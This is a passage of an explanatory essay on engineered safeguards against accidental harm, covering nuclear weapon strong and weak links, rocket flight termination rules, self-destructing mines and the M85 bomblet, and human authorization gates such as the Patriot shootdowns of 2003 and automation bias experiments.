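Before and after Goldsboro, engineers' calculations relied on similar luck. According to Plummer and Greenwood, engineers kept circuits well apart and then assumed that an accident would disable whatever it damaged. They assumed, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Analysts used these assumptions in fault trees and computer models to calculate the probability of a detonation.

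Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might not disable the weapon, and could cause further damage that made its behavior even less predictable. Donnell (2011) reports in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that cables, circuit boards and safety switches unpredictably let electricity through to the weapon's charging circuits when Sandia tested them in accident conditions.

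The models also covered only one kind of damage at a time. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. Wolfgang (2012) explains in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Donnell concludes that designers should assume fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity all occur in one accident, possibly in the worst order.

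### A barrier, a lock and a part that melts

The design that Sandia developed from the late 1960s begins with an exclusion region, a volume inside the weapon where a barrier shields the parts essential to a detonation from electrical and other energy. A barrier that blocked all energy would prevent deliberate detonation as well as accidental detonation, so it needs a gate that can let energy through when the weapon is meant to detonate.

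That gate is the strong link, a rugged mechanical device that normally blocks the path into the exclusion region. It opens only when its motors or solenoids move in a set pattern called the unique signal, often 24 events of two kinds. Most strong links allow only one attempt, and the mechanism locks if an event arrives out of order.

Random noise in which both kinds of event were equally likely would have a 1 in 2²⁴ chance, or about one in 17 million, of matching a 24-event pattern. Real interference is rarely that random. Alternating current and vibrating contacts produce regular sequences, so designers choose irregular patterns that those sources are unlikely to produce. A weapon typically has two strong links of different types with different patterns. In the first generation, one responded to a signal of human intent and the other to a signal that the weapon was on its intended trajectory.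 The intent signal directly addresses the problem at Goldsboro because a fall cannot generate it.

The unique signal also reduces how much of the system engineers have to understand. They need to show that the signal's source will not send it by mistake and that the strong link will not open without it. The wiring between them can behave in any way, provided no component there stores the pattern, since a fault could release a stored pattern. The pattern need not be secret, because its purpose is to protect against accidents. Coded locks called permissive action links keep unauthorized people from using the weapon.

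No barrier survives every fire, so the design also includes a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early and permanently in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, made from materials with a low melting point. Once it melts, the weapon cannot detonate, even if the strong links later fail and let current through.

### A fire, minute by minute

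Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, work through an invented fire that resembles the results of real analyses. In their example the weak link fails at 310°C on average and the strong link at 560°C. Their formulas give the following temperatures for an average pair.

| Time in fire | Weak link | Strong link | Condition of the weapon |
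|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10°C | 10°C | Gate closed, capacitor works |
| 5 minutes | 119°C | 222°C | Gate closed, capacitor works |
| 10 minutes | 258°C | 412°C | Gate closed, capacitor works |
| 11.9 minutes | 310°C, fails | 475°C | Gate closed, weapon can no longer fire |
| 14.8 minutes | Already failed | 560°C, fails | Gate unreliable, weapon can no longer fire |

For the first 11.9 minutes, the weapon could still detonate, and the strong link keeps stray electricity away from it. For the next three minutes, both the strong link and the melted capacitor prevent detonation, and after that only the capacitor does.

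If the strong link failed first, the barrier would be unreliable while the capacitor still worked. Safety would then depend on whether burning wires happened to deliver the right current, and the design was meant to avoid having to predict that. In this example the strong link is always hotter than the weak link, so if both failed at the same temperature, the strong link would fail first. Even with the 250-degree gap between their failure temperatures, a three-minute delay in heating the weak link would make either link about equally likely to fail first.

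The temperatures at which individual links fail also vary. Helton and colleagues assume these temperatures are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 8°C for the weak link and 18°C for the strong link. For each temperature at which a strong link might fail, they calculate when the strong link gets that hot, how hot the weak link is by then and what share of weak links would still be working. They add up these shares, weighted by how likely each strong-link failure temperature is, and get a probability of 1.5 in 100,000 that the strong link fails first.

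This is the probability of losing assured safety, not of a nuclear detonation, because the weapon does not necessarily detonate when a strong link fails. The result depends heavily on how much the links' failure temperatures vary. In another example, the weak link can fail between 200°C and 600°C and the strong link between 500°C and 1,000°C. The two heat up at nearly the same rate, and the strong link fails first in 3.7% of cases.

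### The 1968 criteria

The limits that US weapons have to meet come from a letter of 14 March 1968. Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, sent it to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then responsible for designing the weapons. Wolfgang quotes its two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

- In normal environments, at most 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime.
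- In abnormal environments, at most 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per exposure or accident.

Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage and operation, in which the weapon should remain fully reliable. Abnormal environments are conditions in which it is not expected to, such as a fire or a crash. Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which in the letter meant launch. In Wolfgang's summary of the criteria, a detonation is any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

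The second limit takes the accident as given, so designers cannot meet it by claiming that crashes are rare or pilots careful.

The accident record provides almost no evidence that weapons meet the safety requirement. US nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests of one design, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of detonation per accident would be about 9%. The accidents involved many designs, and some of the weapons did not have their nuclear capsules in place, so the bound for any one design is higher.

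Wolfgang considers a failure probability of one in a million almost impossible to verify by testing, because the tests would use up far more parts than the factories make for the weapons. He describes a notional warhead with three safety switches in series, each with at most a one in 1,000 chance of opening the path by mistake. Together they meet the limit of one in a billion for normal conditions. For an accident, he assumes that the first switch, an ordinary one, has already failed. The other two are strong links, and together they meet the limit of one in a million until a fire destroys them. The weak link should have failed by then.

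Even the 3,000 or so failure-free trials needed to show a failure probability of one in 1,000 would be hard to arrange because, as Donnell notes, testing finished hardware under accident conditions often destroys it. Sandia Lab News (2013) marked the completion of the 1,000th strong link for the W76-1, a refurbished missile warhead. If every trial destroyed a device, the test would have required about three times that many. The figure must therefore rest largely on analysis of the design, tests of its parts and control over manufacturing.

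### What engineers still have to predict

Donnell bases the argument on what he calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as a material's melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength. Engineers can measure these properties on samples and check that each production batch uses the right material. They must still predict that the capacitor will melt, that the barrier and strong links will hold until it does, and that no accident will produce the unique signal, but they do not have to predict what the other circuits will do.

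Donnell goes further, saying the design should be safe in any accident, including one nobody has considered. The calculations by Helton and colleagues support a narrower claim. In their model, the order in which the links fail depends on how fast each one heats up, and in practice the link temperatures come from a demanding simulation of a particular fire. Placing the two links side by side makes the details of the fire matter less, but this is not always possible. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, the capacitor was sometimes located away from the strong link, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link while the capacitor still worked.

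Designers later found other gaps. An accident could expose the detonator cables where they left the barrier, so current might bypass the strong links. A high enough voltage could also jump across the open contacts of a strong link. Later models moved a small explosive pellet out of line with the detonator, or replaced the contacts with a magnetic switch. These improvements also show that the original claim of safety in any accident depended on engineers having found every path into the exclusion region.

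The two strong links are not always fully independent either. Plummer and Greenwood say that each should ideally have its own weak link, but lack of space sometimes prevents this. If both share one capacitor as their weak link and it survives too long in a fire, both lose their backup.

Tests of whole weapons could reveal such problems, but only for the accidents that testers choose to stage. Donnell says that destructive tests in the specified accident conditions are prohibitively expensive, that the necessary facilities don't exist, and that no number of tests would be enough because it is uncertain which accidents are possible. Sandia has kept refining the calculations instead. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) extends them to links that fail under pressure and to links whose failure point changes during the accident.

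Strong and weak links also do not stop the conventional explosive from detonating and scattering plutonium. This happened when a B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966. Crews later removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Reducing this risk requires a less sensitive explosive.

### Weapons without the new parts

The new design did not make weapons already in service any safer. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that in 1974 Sandia questioned the safety of air-delivered weapons on quick-reaction alert. A formal review of the stockpile followed. It found that nobody could predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation in some accident conditions, or show by analysis how unsafe a weapon was, according to the National Security Archive's account, which draws on Brodie's history. Senior officials noted that no accidental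 detonation had occurred and chose further study and gradual replacement, but the absence of a detonation in 32 accidents was a weak reason to wait.

Sandia then identified four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules air-defense missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but Brodie still listed the same four weapons as a concern in 1987. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile had no strong links that required a unique signal, because their firing systems had no room for such links.

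Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern US weapon systems followed the principles of the new design. Donnell had noted in 2011, however, that many safety components in the stockpile were first-generation devices from the 1970s. Plummer and Greenwood had found the hot-spot problem in that generation of devices.

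## Self-destruct systems on test ranges and in munitions

Engineers on test ranges often limit harm by causing an explosion, whereas fuzes and strong links limit it by preventing one. A flight termination system ends a vehicle's flight, often by destroying the vehicle, before it can endanger people outside a cleared area. Its operators need to know where a missile is and how far its wreckage could travel, and the charges have to work. They do not need to know why the missile has gone off course or what it would have done next.

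Some mines and bomblets also destroy themselves to protect people who enter the area after the fighting. The evidence for these devices is weaker, as one of the best-regarded designs failed about ten times as often in combat as its supporters had claimed.

### How a range ends a flight

US test ranges share a standard for this equipment, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, current edition 2025). It treats the termination system as part of a larger flight safety system that also tracks the vehicle and receives data on its condition. A person or a computer compares the track with preset limits, often drawn on a map as destruct lines, and orders termination if the vehicle crosses them.

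Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches the vehicle's track and sends the destruct command by radio. A receiver on the vehicle passes the command to arming devices, which keep the charges from going off by accident, much as a fuze does for a warhead. In newer rockets, an onboard computer compares the track with the limits and gives the command. The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan reported in Aerospace America in 2023 that a Falcon 9 launched in 2017 was the first rocket to leave Cape Canaveral without an officer ready to send the command. A NASA manager told him that a person typically needs three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard system needs milliseconds. The onboard system also keeps working once the rocket is over the horizon, out of view of the range's antennas.

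On a liquid-fueled rocket, the charges usually cut open the tanks to disperse the propellant. RCC 319 requires termination to be irrevocable and to remove the thrust from every stage that could reach a protected area. The debris must not endanger protected areas even in the worst expected wind, and the charges must not detonate the propellant. Aircraft may not need explosives, because their termination system can move the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls out of controlled flight and cannot glide.

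### Drawing a destruct line

A destruct line must be far enough from the people it protects to allow for the distance a vehicle travels between crossing the line and breaking up, plus the distance its pieces travel afterward.

A hypothetical rocket turns toward a town and flies level at 300 meters per second, two kilometers above the ground. If it is destroyed there, its pieces take about 20 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. Suppose the breakup throws some of them forward at an extra 50 meters per second, and wind and tracking errors add half a kilometer.

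| | Officer on the ground | Onboard computer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between crossing the line and breakup | 5 s | 0.1 s |
| Distance covered during the delay | 1.5 km | 0.03 km |
| Forward travel of the falling debris | 6 km | 6 km |
| Extra travel of pieces thrown forward | 1 km | 1 km |
| Wind and tracking errors | 0.5 km | 0.5 km |
| Minimum distance from line to town | 9 km | 7.5 km |

The faster system lets the range move the line 1.5 km closer to the town, which leaves more room for a rocket that strays and then recovers. Most of the distance between the line and the town allows for how far the debris travels, which faster electronics cannot reduce. A real rocket's speed and height change throughout the flight, so ranges usually calculate at each moment where the debris would land and compare this with the limits.

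All of this still requires prediction, but mostly of how objects fall, which engineers understand much better than how a faulty guidance program behaves. They are less certain about who is underneath. In 2011 an unarmed Minuteman missile launched from the California coast headed inland instead of out to sea, and officials at Vandenberg Air Force Base destroyed it. Nobody was hurt, but one of the commanders told O'Callaghan that they could not confirm whether anyone was in the area where the debris fell.

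### The US launch rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under 14 CFR Part 450. The eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the online text as of August 2026, limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch. It also limits the chance of a casualty to one in a million for any individual member of the public, and sets the same limit on the chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft.

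These limits take into account how likely the vehicle is to fail, so a sufficiently reliable rocket could meet them even if each failure would be disastrous. A separate provision on high-consequence events addresses that possibility. In every phase of flight, the operator must protect people in uncontrolled areas in one of three ways:

- using flight abort, which means ending the flight when the vehicle crosses set limits
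- ensuring that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties
- establishing that the vehicle has enough demonstrated reliability, as agreed with the FAA

Conditional expected casualties are the average number of casualties if the failure does happen. Using this measure means setting the probability of a demand to 1, as a fuze analyst does with a software trigger. The first two options are therefore consequence-based. Demonstrated reliability is a behavior-based argument, although the regulation ties the reliability an operator must show to the harm a failure would do. High reliability is also hard to demonstrate, since 100 flights without a failure establish, at 95% confidence, only that a rocket fails in fewer than about 3% of flights.

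The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a presentation on the rule, notes that an operator whose vehicle already meets the 0.001 limit may still choose flight abort to satisfy other safety criteria.

The reliability required of the flight safety system depends on how much harm it has to prevent. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties, the equipment on the vehicle and any equipment on the ground must each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. If both only just meet that requirement and termination needs both, the whole system works about 99.8% of the time.

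A less reliable system is acceptable when conditional expected casualties are between 0.001 and 0.01. The regulation does not specify a minimum reliability for this range, but draft guidance in the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) proposed 0.900 at 95% confidence. Under the draft, analysts would also treat a system as having zero reliability if it cannot survive the conditions in which it may have to act.

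### How much the operator must still know about the rocket

The rocket's own reliability still matters even with a termination system that has a reliability of 0.999. Suppose a stray rocket would cause two casualties on average if nobody stopped it, and successful termination hurts no one. Without a termination system, the operator could meet the collective limit of 0.0001 only if the rocket went astray no more than once in 20,000 launches. Supporting that claim by testing alone would take about 60,000 flights without a failure.

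With a system that fails once in 1,000 demands, the calculation becomes

probability that the rocket goes astray × 1/1,000 × 2 ≤ 0.0001,

so the rocket may go astray as often as once in 20 launches. About 60 flights without a failure would support that. An operator who refused to make any claim about the rocket, and set the probability of a demand to 1, would get 0.002 expected casualties, which is 20 times the limit. In this example the termination system reduces the claim about the rocket to one that a flight record can support, but some claim remains.

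Another provision of Part 450, physical containment, requires less prediction. The operator must show that the vehicle does not have enough energy for its hazards to reach beyond a hazard area, and must clear that area of the public. Whichever way the vehicle turns, it cannot get far enough to hurt anyone outside the area.

Operators who rely on flight abort must also plan for the safety system to fail. The limits must allow for the delay before the system acts, and the risk analysis must cover both a working system and a failed one. The system must end the flight if the vehicle approaches conditions that could disable the system and might then cross a limit, or if the tracking data become invalid and further flight could cross a limit. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) offers one accepted way to show compliance, though operators may propose others.

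Such caution sometimes ends the flight of a working rocket. In May 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it at an altitude of 224 km. The company later traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment. A safeguard that errs toward stopping the vehicle makes the public safer at the expense of the mission's reliability, a tradeoff similar to the one fuze designers make when they accept some duds.

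### Keeping the safeguard separate

Part 450 and RCC 319 both require a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Under Part 450, whether an operator needs such a system depends on the possible casualties. RCC 319 applies after a range has decided that one is necessary, and it covers how to build it in much more detail.

The central requirement is that the termination system be able to operate without any other vehicle system, and that no failure elsewhere on the vehicle can stop it. It must have its own primary power supply. It may share a component with the rest of the vehicle only if the range approves and the developer shows that sharing does not reduce its reliability. It may connect to other vehicle systems for a few purposes, such as arming, sending data to the ground or shutting down the engines.

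The system must also survive any single failure. Designers normally duplicate its components, give each set its own battery, cables and connectors, and mount the sets as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of a rocket. Where practical, they also point duplicate parts in different directions, so that one shock does not strike both along the same axis. A passive part such as an antenna does not need a duplicate, and small vehicles may lack room to separate the sets.

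For a remotely piloted aircraft with its own autopilot, RCC 319 requires a termination path independent of the normal control link. The control link can serve as a backup, but it must not be able to override or disable the independent path. This independence avoids the weakness Fowler warned about in drone fuzes, where one flight computer could supply every signal the safeguard relied on.

Independence is harder to judge in onboard systems because they need tracking data as well as charges. If the guidance computer and the termination computer used the same faulty position sensor, the vehicle could leave its planned path while both computers showed it on course. RCC 319 therefore extends its survivability requirements to the tracking equipment of autonomous systems. Part 450 requires a test team from outside the development organization to check safety-critical software. The safety argument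 still depends partly on predicting behavior, but only that of a simple program, as with the logic in an electronic fuze.

Unless the range waives its control of the system, its own staff operate the termination consoles, so the people who want the flight to succeed don't decide whether to end it. This decision matters as much as the equipment. In 1996, a Long March 3B rocket drifted off course after launch from Xichang in southwest China and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. The rocket carried a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China had decided not to use it, for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

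Under RCC 319, a system meets the 0.999 requirement if its developer follows the standard's design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. As with strong links, the figure does not come from thousands of full trials, so it depends on the design rules covering every important way to fail.

### Starship, April 2023

The first launch of SpaceX's full Starship vehicle, on 20 April 2023 from Boca Chica, Texas, exposed a failure mode that its designers had missed. The rocket left its planned path and the onboard safety system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter from the FAA to SpaceX (2023).

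The letter does not give the length of the delay. O'Callaghan put it at about 40 seconds, and Fortune (2023), citing SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, reported nearly a minute. Both are far longer than any delay a range would plan for.

SpaceX said the safety system had fired all its detonators as expected. Musk said the charges took too long to rupture the tanks and the vehicle needed a much longer detonation cord, the explosive line that cuts it open. He thought thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped to break up the vehicle. An engineer from another company saw venting in the video shortly after the three-minute mark, which may have come from the charges opening the tanks without destroying the vehicle. The FAA accepted the root causes in SpaceX's investigation, but its letter does not explain the delay, and O'Callaghan found no official public account of it. Musk's explanation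 is plausible, but outsiders could not check it.

The investigation listed 63 corrective actions for the whole flight, including more analysis and testing of the onboard safety system, changes to prevent leaks and fires, and a stronger launch pad. SpaceX said in September that it had upgraded the safety system, and it began installing a new one on the next vehicle that month. The FAA would not allow another launch until it had evidence that SpaceX had carried out the corrective actions.

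If Musk was right, the computer recognized the problem and the detonators fired, so the parts that engineers can most easily test all worked. The mistake was assuming that firing the detonators would quickly destroy a vehicle of this size. Duplicate computers and detonators don't protect against that mistake, because both sets would trigger the same inadequate cut. The flight would have counted as a success in a reliability figure based only on whether the charges fire.

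Nobody was hurt, because the rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, but the same delay near a town could have been deadly. In the worked example, the onboard system needs a destruct line 7.5 km from the edge of the town. If the engines kept running for 40 seconds after the command, the rocket would travel 12 km and be 4.5 km past that edge, still intact.

### Mines with a time limit

On a test range, the people at risk are outside the area during the flight. Mines mainly endanger people who return later, so a mine's safeguard has to act after a delay and without anyone watching.

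*Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to the UN treaty on conventional weapons, sets rules for mines that armies deliver from a distance by artillery, rocket or aircraft. Such mines are hard to map and fence off. They must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation mechanism, according to the summary in *CCW Amended Protocol II*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The first blows the mine up, and the second disables it when an essential component, typically a battery, runs out.

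Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

For 10,000 activated mines, the limits allow the following:

| Time after delivery | Mines that may remain |
|---|---|
| Before 30 days | Up to 10,000 |
| After 30 days | Up to 1,000 that have not self-destructed |
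| After 120 days | Up to 10 that still work as mines |

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation has to disable at least 990 of them. A shared cause of failure can sometimes help here, unlike in a fuze. If a dead battery stops both the self-destruct timer and an electronic trigger, the mine doesn't self-destruct, but it no longer works as a mine either. Damage that stops the timer but leaves a mechanical trigger intact would be much worse.

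The limits give civilians little protection in the first 30 days, when every mine may still be live. They also cover only activated mines, so a mine that breaks on landing and never arms is not counted, even though it still contains explosive.

### The M85 in Lebanon

Duds of this last kind became central to a dispute over the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet that artillery shells scatter in large numbers. An impact fuze is meant to set it off when it lands, and a delayed self-destruct device is meant to set it off if the fuze fails. During negotiations on a treaty to ban cluster munitions, some governments proposed an exemption for bomblets with self-destruct devices or with failure rates below a set limit, such as 1%.

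*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) tested that proposal against what deminers found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used M85 bomblets in 2006. Most published claims put the bomblet's failure rate below 1%. At three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, and the paper's overall estimate was about 10%.

Norway's government paid for the study and had an interest in the result, since it had already suspended use of its own M85 stockpile and opposed the exemption. But the method tended to lower the measured failure rate, because the researchers left out cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. They also judged that conditions in Lebanon were generally favorable for the bomblet. A rate just above 1% would be difficult to reconcile with their findings.

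The main technical reason was common-cause failure. Many of the duds had been visibly damaged by ejection from the shell, excessive spin, collisions or nearby explosions. The damage had interrupted arming, so neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct device could work. Other duds had fully armed, and King and colleagues thought a faulty explosive component was the most likely reason that both devices had failed.

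A shared cause of failure sets a lower limit on the total probability of failure, as the stray voltage does in Fowler's example. If damage before arming disables 10% of bomblets, at least 10% will be duds, however good the self-destruct device is.

Tests had hidden this partly because they took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze is more likely to work and the self-destruct device rarely has to act. If the impact fuze sets off 990 of 1,000 bomblets, only ten test the self-destruct device. Even if the device works all ten times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. King and colleagues also noted that tests rarely reproduce aging, rough handling and human error.

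Some sources avoided the problem by quoting a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% of bomblets. King and colleagues rejected the distinction between hazardous and other duds. They cited tests in which unarmed bomblets became armed and then detonated under forces comparable to those of rough handling or transport.

The self-destruct device may still have helped. The M85 left a lower share of duds than American bomblets without the device, although differences in age, storage and manufacture could also explain this. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* reports that clearance experts estimated an average failure rate of about 25% for many of the submunitions Israel used.

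The argument has returned as some European governments reconsider the ban. Lithuania, which has withdrawn from the treaty, argued that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms reduce the humanitarian concern. Norwegian People's Aid rejected this in a notice accompanying the 2025 re-release of its *M85* (2007), saying that no submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. That is a broad claim to rest largely on one design, even a highly regarded one. The organization's stronger point is that even at 1%, the cluster munitions used in Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

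### From the range to the battlefield

Unlike the M85, which carried its safeguard in combat, a weapon tested with a flight termination system usually goes into combat without it. RCC 319 requires the system to work only while the range is responsible for the flight's safety. During that time, the range controls the area below, assigns the radio frequency and has its own staff at the console. In combat, an enemy can jam the command link, and if losing the link triggered destruction, jamming would destroy the weapon. There may also be no empty ground where the debris could fall.

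An autonomous weapon can have a perfect safety record on the range and still be dangerous in use. Suppose a drone makes 200 test flights, range staff terminate four of them, and nobody is hurt. The absence of injuries is evidence about the drone and the termination system together. For the drone without that system, the relevant figure is the 2% of flights that staff terminated, any of which could have ended in harm. That figure applies only to conditions like those on the range.

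In combat, designers can still limit how far a weapon flies. A drone that flies at 30 meters per second for up to 40 minutes cannot get more than 72 km from its launch point in still air, whatever its software does. A separate timer that cuts the motor after ten minutes reduces that distance to about 18 km and the area at risk to one sixteenth. Part 450 allows similar physical containment, but it also requires the launch operator to clear the area of people. An army usually cannot do this, so the safety of anyone within those 18 km still depends on the software choosing its targets correctly.

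## Human authorization before a weapon fires

An army that cannot clear people out of a drone's reach can still require a person's approval before the drone fires. An authorization gate is a point where a system cannot proceed without such approval. Some gates physically withhold something the weapon needs, such as a code or a second key. Others require an operator to judge what the machine proposes, for example by approving or rejecting a target.

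A single button can both block the firing circuit and let an operator refuse a wrong launch. If the circuit runs through the button and the software cannot bypass it, engineers can test the button like any other blocking circuit. Testing whether the operator will refuse a wrong launch is much harder, because the decision depends on what the operator knows, and much of that comes from the machine.

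### Codes and second keys

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, are physical gates. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO, many of which sat on allied bases. The lock interrupts a circuit or mechanism needed to arm the weapon. Senior commanders hold the code and release it only with an order to use the weapon. Later versions also limit the number of wrong attempts. If a lock takes a six-digit code and allows ten attempts, a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000. Designers place the lock deep inside the weapon, so bypassing it would require taking the weapon apart.

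The two-person rule guards against a single disloyal or unstable insider. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In Minuteman missile launch centers, two officers must turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. A second launch center normally has to send the launch command as well.

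These gates need people to manage them properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force had set the unlock code on its missiles to eight zeros for years. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the lock provided almost no protection even though it worked as designed.

Even a well-managed lock does not prevent a launch on a bad order. Two launch officers who receive a valid order will both turn their keys, even if the order rests on a false warning. Requiring two officers makes it unlikely that one person will act without authority, but it does not protect against a mistake that reaches both of them in the same message.

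### Patriot in 2003

The person who judges what the machine proposes is responsible for catching its mistakes. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defense system had this job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In one mode the crew must approve each launch, and in another the system fires unless the crew stops it.

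In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on their screen showed one coming straight at them.

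The crew sent the track an identification query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic.

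The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men aboard the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

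On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the track as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado's loss crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared, a commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers. He did not mean for them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. In his account, the crew removed the last physical barrier to a launch without realizing that the computer could then fire without another human decision.

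Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot, also acting on an automatic warning, mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt no one.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the campaign in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It credited Patriot with eight confirmed successes and one probable success against nine ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft also flew some 41,000 sorties in a theater with about 60 Patriot units. If every unit could have observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances (41,000 × 60) to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three errors in a few weeks, and even that rate is impractical to confirm by testing.

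The Board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that the crews had an inadequate picture of the airspace. It also described Patriot as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles and its air force stayed on the ground, so nearly everything in the air was friendly. The Board recommended giving operators more control and supporting this with new software, displays and training.

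### Why the crew was not a second safeguard

The Tornado nominally had two protections, the computer's classification and the launch crew's judgment. Suppose the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 encounters, and a crew with its own view of the sky would make the same mistake once in 100. If the errors were independent, a wrong launch would follow in one encounter out of 100,000.

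But the relevant figure is how often the crew approves a launch when the computer is already wrong. A crew that sees only the computer's symbol might approve nine times out of ten. The risk is then

1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000,

which is 90 times higher than the calculation that assumes independence. Making the crew more careful helps little if everything they can examine comes from the same source.

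The identification query was meant to supply separate evidence, and it probably would have if the transponder had worked. Because the transponder failed, the crew received no reply, which was consistent with the computer's mistaken classification of the aircraft as a missile. The Army had also trained the crew to treat the system's classifications as reliable, which made them even more dependent on the computer, with disastrous results when it was wrong.

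### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. All of them had gauges that were always correct, and half also had an automated aid that was usually correct. Participants without the aid responded to 97% of the events that required action, while those with it responded to only 59% of the events that it failed to report. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, participants followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

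These participants did have separate, perfectly reliable information, which suggests that adding another display may not fix a gate. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs and found that two people missed failures and followed bad advice as often as one person did. Training about the bias led people to follow bad advice less often but did not reduce missed failures. The two-person rule works against a rogue insider because the second person has different intentions, but it offers much less protection against a misleading display when both people see the same screen.

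*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes experiments closer to a military decision. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot gave an opinion that the experimenters had chosen at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell considerably. This shows that a person's review adds little when their own evidence is weak. It does not show that people defer to any machine whatever the evidence, because changing one's mind is reasonable when memory is poor and the adviser seems competent.

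The effect varies with people's experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias leveled off among people who knew more. This gives some support for training, but the participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake. None of these experiments tested trained crews at an air-defense console, so their percentages should not be used in a weapon's fault tree.

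### When a person can stop a wrong shot

Supporters of human authorization can reply that the Tornado's crew never had a fair chance. They can argue that authorization works if the person has separate information and enough time to use it, and if nothing terrible happens when the person hesitates or does nothing.

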